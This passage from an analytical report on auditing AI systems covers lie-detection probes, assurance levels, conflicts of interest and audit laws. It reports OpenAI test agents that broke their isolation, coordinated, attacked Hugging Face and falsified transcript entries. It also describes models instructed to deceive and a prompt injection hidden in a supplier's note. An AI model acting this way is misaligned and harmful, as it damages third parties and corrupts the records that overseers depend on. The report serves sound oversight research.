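Each probe's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen doctored answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the program's final answers scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69. Probes with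 more data did better, but extra data made little difference beyond about 100 queries.

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used four publicly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie only if the model got the statement wrong when instructed to deceive but right when not. The probe received the question and the answer but not the instructions. The table shows average AUROC.

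| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one of a model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts slightly outperformed a probe with no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit of access came from that one layer, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. On the Mistral model, full access added 0.21, and extra data could make up for missing layers. A rule about access based on tests of Gemma might give an auditor of Mistral's model too little access.

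Even a detector that scores 0.98 can flag more honest answers than lies if lies are rare. A score of 0.98 roughly corresponds to catching 93% of lies and wrongly flagging 7% of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, such a detector flags 93 lies and 693 honest answers.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In one test, models denied knowing something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds, and was close to 0.5 on one of them. Additional transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probe learned to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of dishonesty in general. An auditor who reports a very accurate lie detector should therefore say which kinds of lie it was tested on.

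### What the simulations can tell an auditor

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on audits should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. If a bank will not let a fairness auditor see inside its model, the auditor might reasonably accept many more queries instead. But if the auditor suspects that the bank is doctoring the answers, more queries of the same kind would not help. The auditor would need to see inside the model, or send queries as an ordinary customer so that the bank does not know which answers to doctor.

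The figures are a poor guide to real audits. The researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor would not, and the programs in the first two audits took only five inputs. Other methods might achieve more with the same resources. However, the trade-off charts show the best of the 64 attempts, so an auditor with one attempt should expect to do worse. The researchers counted only the size of the probe as computing power, but a real auditor may use far more to run the audited model or read its records. A dishonest company could also falsify the internal layers it shows an auditor, although this would be harder than changing an answer.

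The experiments also left out documents, interviews and time. Goyal and colleagues say that others could test these in the same way, but it is hard to see how to simulate an engineer informally mentioning a worrying result.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much of it relies on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, examines more of the company and relies less on its claims.

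| Level | What the audit requires | What confidence it allows | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assessment mainly of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The system has the properties described, if the company's information is right | Starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader look at risks across the company | Conclusions about the company as well as its systems, with less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
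| AAL-3 | Assessment of all relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Greater confidence, but not enough to rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible; research and early trials |
| AAL-4 | The same breadth, with the fewest assumptions | The auditor can rule out deception that would materially change the result | Not yet feasible; research, with trials later |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, which means that many outside assessments at the time did not reach even this lowest level. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, a company that tried to deceive its auditors might succeed. A favourable report at either level is therefore more reliable when the company is honest but may have made mistakes than when it is dishonest.

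They want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm before anyone outside can use it, for example if someone steals it or it misbehaves while working for its own developers. An auditor who tests only the public product would miss both. The auditor may need to see how the company allocates its computing power, what its board has discussed and how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Because models change often, a report should also list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings should lapse when an important assumption stops being true.

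The levels are useful mainly as a common vocabulary. A single number can leave out important differences in access, since an auditor might see every relevant transcript but no board papers. Three of the paper's many authors also worked at METR, which would probably get more work if companies aimed for AAL-2.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers from outside AI safety organisations investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in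 unusual detail.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, the full extent of the breach, or how training had produced the behaviour. Their work was closer to an accident investigation than to an audit in the strict sense, because it established what had happened without judging OpenAI against any criteria.

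OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked. It had chosen the additional transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators' first draft said they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the transcripts were.

To check, the investigators used their copy of the agents' message board. On a second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They could identify who had written only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.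 The investigators believe these contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week they studied.

If the investigators had relied on the first 285 transcripts, they could have described an attack without having seen most of it. This could have happened even if OpenAI hid nothing, because it was still working out what had occurred. An auditor should therefore ask for a second, independently made record to check against the first. The message board served that purpose here, though OpenAI supplied it too.

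The investigators could not query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the agents had done, but could not test whether the model would have done something worse in a slightly different situation.

The investigators had plenty of computing power. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and eventually let them use the models up to ten times as fast. They needed this because many transcripts were too long for a person to read in the time available, so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts also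 contained entries that the agents had falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious. The system under audit, as well as the company, can therefore falsify evidence.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators were free to describe the terms of their work. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment apart from the free computing.

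On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the investigation had some features of AAL-2, including unpublished transcripts and staff interviews, but it was much narrower in scope, covering one incident and leaving out OpenAI's safeguards and decisions. Readers can be fairly confident in its account of what the agents did, but it offers almost no evidence about whether OpenAI would prevent the next incident.

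### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report relied on much less information. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument using only the internal version of the report. The work began before METR received employee-like access.

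Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic also published a redacted version, *Risk Report* (2026). The internal version contained examples that the public version did not, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not reverse the overall verdict, but anyone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards.

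The review still depended on Anthropic's account of its own work. Jurkovic and colleagues could find weak arguments in the report, but if Anthropic had left out a failed test, they would have had no obvious way to find out. That puts the review at or below AAL-1. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. If a company can suppress unfavorable reviews, the favorable ones that appear are weaker evidence, because readers don't know how many were suppressed. This review was critical, and Anthropic neither blocked it nor removed anything from it.

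METR had much deeper access for a study, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers advance. It had the right to remove any non-public information, which went beyond the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

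As part of the same work, METR reviewed another section of the August risk report, using the private version and extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

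Deeper access thus helped METR make a better-founded judgement, but the public saw less of the evidence behind it. Outsiders can check at least part of the reasoning in the October review against the public risk report. For much of the November assessment they have to trust METR, so it matters more who chooses and pays the auditor. METR clearly thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. In a progress report for its supporters that June, METR (2026) wrote that broad analysis and deep access had let it put a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR has an interest in saying so, but its experience at OpenAI, where it began with access to less than a third of the relevant activity, suggests the same.

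### What a report should disclose about access

A company can have good reasons to keep evidence confidential, but it seldom has a good reason to hide how much the auditors saw. An audit report should state:

- which version of the system the auditors examined, whether they could send it their own queries, and whether its usual safeguards were on
- how far they could see into the model, and how they checked that it was the same model the company uses or sells
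- who selected the data and transcripts, by what method, and what share of the relevant activity they contain
- how many queries the auditors made, how much computing power they used and who paid for it
- which documents they read, how many staff they interviewed, and whether the company chose the staff or sat in on the interviews
- how long they had, and what they would have done with more time
- which questions were out of scope, and who excluded them
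- what they asked for and did not receive, with the company's reason
- whether the company could edit or block the report, what kinds of information it removed, and whether any of that information affected the conclusions
- which findings rest only on the company's word
- what changes to the system or the company would make the findings out of date.

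## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

An auditor who has seen everything can still leave the most serious problems out of the report. The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord must hire external auditors by 31 December, and each will choose its own. Those auditors will know that they could lose the next contract if their report is harsh. They can please a client without lying, by agreeing to a narrower scope or accepting a weak explanation.

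Accountants and credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so they helped to create one where it did not and measured what happened.

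### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and the chimney, and reported to the state's pollution board.

The board certified auditors and reassessed them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory.

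With the board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
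- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. For soot and dust, auditors there had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. The table gives the results for all pollutants together.

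| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false passes) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a clean factory as dirty, a favourable reading was correct about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one.

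Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. This is strong evidence that the new incentives changed how firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest firms.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The size of the difference is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

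Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Honest audits probably had most effect on the dirtiest factories because they had the most reason to fear the board's penalties. When the board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or had the factory's power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

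The board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced its reform in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. Factories now pay a fixed price, and software picks the auditor, so officials cannot steer a factory towards a friendly auditor.

### How far the result applies to algorithms

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each contributed, or whether random assignment would work alone. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, because reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If checks were the only change, a lenient auditor would still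 have plenty of customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

Pollution measurements are also unusually easy to repeat. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. Some audits of algorithms can be repeated in the same way. A second auditor can recalculate shortlisting rates from a company's records, or run the same X-rays through the same version of a diagnostic program. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company has adequate controls against misuse of its model, because that is a matter of judgement. A regulator that paid auditors for agreeing with a second opinion might encourage them to give the conventional answer.

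For such cases, a regulator could plant a fault in a copy of a program, give the copy to the auditor and see whether the auditor reports the fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. The regulator's test would reveal little about whether the auditor can find other kinds of fault, and the regulator would need the company's help to set it up.

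Random checks also work better on auditors with many clients. If an auditor files false reports on ten clients, checkers who repeat 20% of audits have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the auditor has only one client, the chance is 20%. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and each may have only two or three such clients, so a regulator should have someone repeat part of every audit.

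### Who else could choose and pay

A company that pays for its own audit can reduce the conflict of interest by agreeing to a fixed fee, a term of several years and publication of the report whatever the verdict. The auditor then has less to lose from a harsh report, at least until the term is nearly over. The alternatives are to have someone else choose or pay the auditor, and each has a weakness.

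| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | A harsh auditor may lose the next contract |
| All companies, through a levy | A regulator, or a lottery among qualified auditors | Someone has to set the right fee and decide who is qualified |
| The government | A regulator, which may use its own staff | Too few skilled staff, and political pressure |
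| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer cares mainly about harm it would have to pay for |
| Donors | Usually the auditor, who decides what to examine | The company can refuse access, and donors have interests too |

A levy is closest to the Gujarat reform. But with only five or six auditors in the pool, a lottery could easily pick one that had advised the company or worked for its main competitor, so the regulator would have to exclude those auditors before the draw. An auditor may also need months to understand how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client costs a lot.

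A regulator that audits algorithms itself has no client to please, but it can still miss important faults. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after the Gender Shades audit. They also found that public inspectors in other industries often wait for a complaint or a sign of risk, because they lack the staff to examine everyone. Waiting would be a poor way to catch a hiring program that rejects older applicants, who would have no reason to suspect it.

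Insurers lose money if they cover a system that goes wrong, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that insurers already consider such evidence when they decide what to cover. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $50 million has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that, or about harm to people who will never sue. And if the insurer requires an audit but lets the company arrange it, the company still chooses the auditor.

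### AVERI's donors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is an example of how hard it is to raise money from people with no stake in an audit's result. AVERI is an American non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. One of its founders, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI and was lead author of the paper that proposed AI Assurance Levels. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to cover 14 staff for two years (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). It does not intend to sell audits, though it plans some pilot projects with companies.

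AVERI's donors include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the investor Geoff Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that is writing standards for AI. The insurer could gain if audits against its standards became normal. Its donation gives AVERI a reason to recommend more audits, or audits of a certain kind, but no obvious reason to favour a particular developer.

Current and former employees of frontier developers have also given money, though no executives have. Brundage told Kahn that these people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but some of them may also own shares in these companies, which would lose value after a damning audit.

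Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. AVERI wants auditors to examine these companies, among others. Free use can be a sensible form of support, since METR needed about $400,000 worth of it to investigate OpenAI's agents. But a company can decline to renew it after an unwelcome report.

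Brundage also writes that no donor provides a majority of the money. This rules out the simplest kind of dependence, although one donor could still provide 49%. AVERI has been more open than many research institutes, and its funding seems acceptable for a think tank that mostly publishes proposals. If it starts giving verdicts on companies, it should publish how much each donor gives and what the free use is worth. It should also refuse anything that a company it audits could withdraw because of the result.

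Donations are unlikely to pay for routine audits across the economy. AVERI's fundraising target comes to about $6.5 million a year, even though the organisation does not yet carry out regular audits.

### Keeping the auditor at a distance

Auditors may have worked for the company before or hope to work for it later, whoever pays them. Financial auditing has rules about this that AI auditors could adopt. In the United States, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. This cooling-off period makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly auditor with a job, and it prevents auditors from having to question a recent colleague.

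AI auditing needs cooling-off periods in both directions, because engineers move from developers to auditors as well. But few people have the right skills, and Kahn notes that the companies under audit often lure them away by offering far more money. If every former employee of a developer had to wait five years before auditing it, there might be nobody left who understood its systems. One compromise is to let former employees explain how the company works once they have been gone for a year or two, but bar them from judging any system they helped to build, or any of the company's systems while they own its shares.

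American accounting firms also may not design the financial systems of companies they audit, because they would then be judging their own work. A consultancy that writes an AI developer's safety procedures and later certifies them has the same conflict of interest, and the September accord does not prevent this. An auditor can still recommend repairs, as the Gujarat auditors did, but a firm that also sells the repairs has a reason to find faults it can fix and to approve the result.

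The company can also become too involved in the auditor's work. pymetrics, which sold tests for screening job applicants, paid for an audit of its software, and several of its employees co-wrote the resulting study. When the company marketed this as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter. The published study did include the full method and results, so outsiders could at least examine them. HireVue, a competitor, required people to accept a confidentiality agreement before reading its audit report.

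Another common proposal is to make companies change auditors regularly. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported this, but Congress did not require it. In Gujarat, auditors misreported widely despite the three-year limit. A factory that had to give up one lenient auditor could hire another. Rotation is more useful when someone other than the company chooses the replacement.

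### What auditors reported in 2022

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) give the best early picture of the people involved in auditing algorithms. They listed 438 such people at 189 organisations, interviewed leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, so the percentages rest on small numbers, and most respondents were American.

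Of the auditors, 7% used a standard framework and set of tools. The rest had largely built their own, which made their verdicts hard to compare. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their methods, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Auditors often withheld this material because clients had required confidentiality. Yet 82% of respondents supported publishing at least part of an audit's results.

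Auditors also had little power to make companies act on their findings. Among those surveyed, 80% had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% had no commitment from the audited company to fix problems by a set time. Some companies were never audited. Several interviewees said that companies preferred not to look for discrimination because knowing about it could increase their legal liability.

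When asked to name the best auditors, respondents chose people who had published their work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues take this as a sign that publishing does not damage an auditor's reputation. They may be right, but auditors who publish are also better known, and two of those named, Raji and Buolamwini, co-wrote the survey.

Respondents ranked 13 possible reforms. A legal requirement for audits came first, while formal accreditation of auditors was among the bottom three. But governments and standards bodies have since put considerable effort into accreditation.

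### Accreditation and professional standards

Accreditation means a recognised body has formally approved an organisation to audit or certify others. In AI, accreditation is most developed for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how a company manages its AI. A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, and a national accreditation body can check that the certifier is competent and impartial.

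Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for those certifiers. It covers conflicts of interest, staff competence, complaints and checks after certification (ISO/IEC, 2025). A compulsory annex deals with how long an audit should take. This addresses one of the faults in Gujarat, where auditors competed on price until the fee no longer covered the work. But the company still chooses and pays the certifier. The standard costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025), so a patient would have to buy it to find out exactly what the certifier of a hospital's supplier had to do.

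In September 2025 UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, reported that seven certifiers were close to completing its accreditation process for ISO/IEC 42001 and that 12 more had applications under way. Its staff were watching certifiers carry out assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. Watching certifiers work is a better test than reading their manuals, but they are likely to take more care when they know they are being observed. Unannounced visits, like the repeat visits in Gujarat, reduce this problem.

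These certificates cover only how a company manages its AI. For other kinds of AI audit, the UK government decided to start by certifying individual professionals. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also considered certifying the methods they use and accrediting their firms, but judged the market too immature for either, partly because a certified method might suggest that experts agreed on how to audit AI when they did not. Some certificates for individuals already existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, and the government found their quality hard to judge.

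The government has since set up a consortium for an initial year, led by BCS, the British professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks as writing a voluntary code of ethics, defining the skills auditors need and working out what information they require from clients. Its members include UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches technology and society, and the standards body BSI, part of which also sells certification. Signing up to the code will be weak evidence of an auditor's good conduct unless a later scheme can expel auditors who break it and clients care whether an auditor has been expelled.

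Auditors also formed the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in late 2023. Its leading members included the heads of Eticas and Babl AI, two companies that sell audits. It planned to train and certify auditors and eventually to investigate members who broke its standards, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Auditors know best how a careless audit goes wrong, but they also have an interest in keeping out competitors and not embarrassing colleagues, so outsiders should have a say in any disciplinary decision. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital are likely to shape what auditing AI comes to mean.

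The Gujarat experiment suggests that accreditation alone is not enough. The regulator had certified every auditor in it, yet under the old system they passed about two-thirds of the readings that were over the limit. Accreditation can exclude people who don't know how to do the work, but someone has to repeat some of the audits to find out whether the others actually do it. Brundage proposes a body for AI modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of American financial auditors. The new body could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

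### When the auditor is also an AI

Auditors increasingly use AI to read records that people don't have time to read. The investigators at OpenAI relied on a model that also ran some of the agents they were studying. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) explains why sharing a model is risky. Two systems built on the same model share its training and therefore many of its mistakes. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note can trick a company's AI into approving a false invoice, it will probably trick an auditor's AI built on the same model. Models also tend to prefer text like their own.

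Suppose that the company's AI and the auditor's AI each miss a share *p* of all faults, and that ρ measures the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The chance that both miss a given fault is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If *p* is 10%, the company's AI misses 100 of every 1,000 faults. An auditor whose misses are unrelated to the AI's would overlook 10 of those 100. With a correlation of 0.44 it would overlook about 50, and with a correlation of 1 it would overlook all of them, even if its overall record is good.

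The figure of 0.44 comes from an earlier study of nine AI judges, which found that together they were equivalent to only about two independent ones. In general, *n* judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.44, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones, so an auditor gains little by adding more. The nine judges were grading text, and the correlation in a real audit could be higher or lower. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate, from values they assumed rather than measured, that an internal audit using the company's own model family would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see.

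Using another developer's model helps, though perhaps less than hoped, since the nine judges came from seven model families. An ordinary program with fixed rules is a more independent check. For example, it can compare each invoice with the original order, and a note from a supplier can't make it ignore a mismatch. People can recheck the most important findings, but even they are not fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. In a classic experiment, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

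Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend grading an audit on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. An audit by a regulator's appointee would score zero if the appointee ran the company's own model on the company's own account of events. The rule is crude, because a grade of 1 for control need not be as bad as a grade of 1 for technology, but it stops a company from using an impressive appointment to distract from a weak method. If a company will not disclose which model its system uses, Ghanem and Al-Bander advise the auditor to assume that its own technology overlaps with the system's.

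An auditor can also measure the overlap by planting known faults in a set of test records. The auditor should count the faults that the company's AI misses and report how many of them its own AI catches. The auditor should also report false alarms, since an AI that flagged every record would catch every fault.

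## Requiring audits by law

A company with something to hide can usually avoid an audit by not commissioning one. A law that requires every company in a market to have an audit removes that choice, along with the self-selection that made TRUSTe's seal misleading. But the law achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them, if the auditor has nothing definite to check, or if nobody acts on the report. Anyone judging such a law can therefore ask who must have an audit, who carries it out, what criteria the auditor applies, who sees the report and what happens after a bad one.

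The table gives the answers to these questions for four laws. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to choose staff. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses the system. The Illinois law covers developers of frontier AI models.

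| | New York City | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers that use certain hiring software | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Who carries it out | An auditor the employer hires | An auditor the platform hires | Often the provider itself, otherwise an approved outside body | An auditor the developer hires |
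| Criteria | A set calculation, with no pass mark | The duties in the DSA | The Act's requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and so on | The law's requirements, including the developer's own safety framework |
| Who sees the report | The public sees a summary | The regulator sees all of it, the public an edited version | Regulators, if they ask | The state and the public see a redacted version |
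| What follows a bad one | Nothing under this law | The platform must respond, and the regulator may fine it for the breach | The provider may not sell the system until it complies | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, if the developer broke its framework |
| First applies | July 2023 | First reports in 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2028 |

### Hiring software in New York

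New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The penalty for breaking these rules is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

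The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose program selected women at a third of the rate for men could comply by publishing that figure. Legislators expected publicity to discourage biased tools, because applicants could avoid employers that used them and employers would look for fairer tools. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so publishing a low ratio also gives a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit.

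Employers can also decide that their software is not covered. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same program. The first interviews whoever scores highest, so it must have the program audited. The second tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than applicants' experience, so it needs no audit. The second employer's recruiters might follow the score just as closely, but an applicant could not know that. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its software is not covered.

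Even an employer that accepts the duty may struggle to get a good audit. Most rent their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors have access to the seller's training data or the program's internal workings. The city regulates employers within its borders but not software companies elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also don't specify whether the audit should cover only the program or the whole hiring process.

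### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

A few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits. They spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

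The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, while others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, put the audit where the students couldn't find it, or sent notices only to people who applied. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot treat a missing audit as a violation because they cannot tell whether the employer needed one. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

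Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also searched in October and November 2023, when the law was new. But if trained students can rarely find any audits, a law that depends on applicants reading them has a problem.

The audits that employers did publish contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, however, said that in their experience many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fell below the threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

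Selective publication could produce such a record even if bad tools were common and auditors never passed one. Suppose that only 50 of 100 tools meet the threshold, and that employers publish all the good results but only two of the bad ones. The public would see 52 audits, 50 of them favourable, and might conclude that 96% of tools were fair. An employer's lawyer might well advise against publishing a bad result, since the maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more.

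The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples are unreliable. Auditors omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, and most of those ratios were for indigenous groups.

### The city's own checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants can't easily complain about a program they don't know about, and *Null Compliance* reports that its researchers had heard of no complaints by publication.

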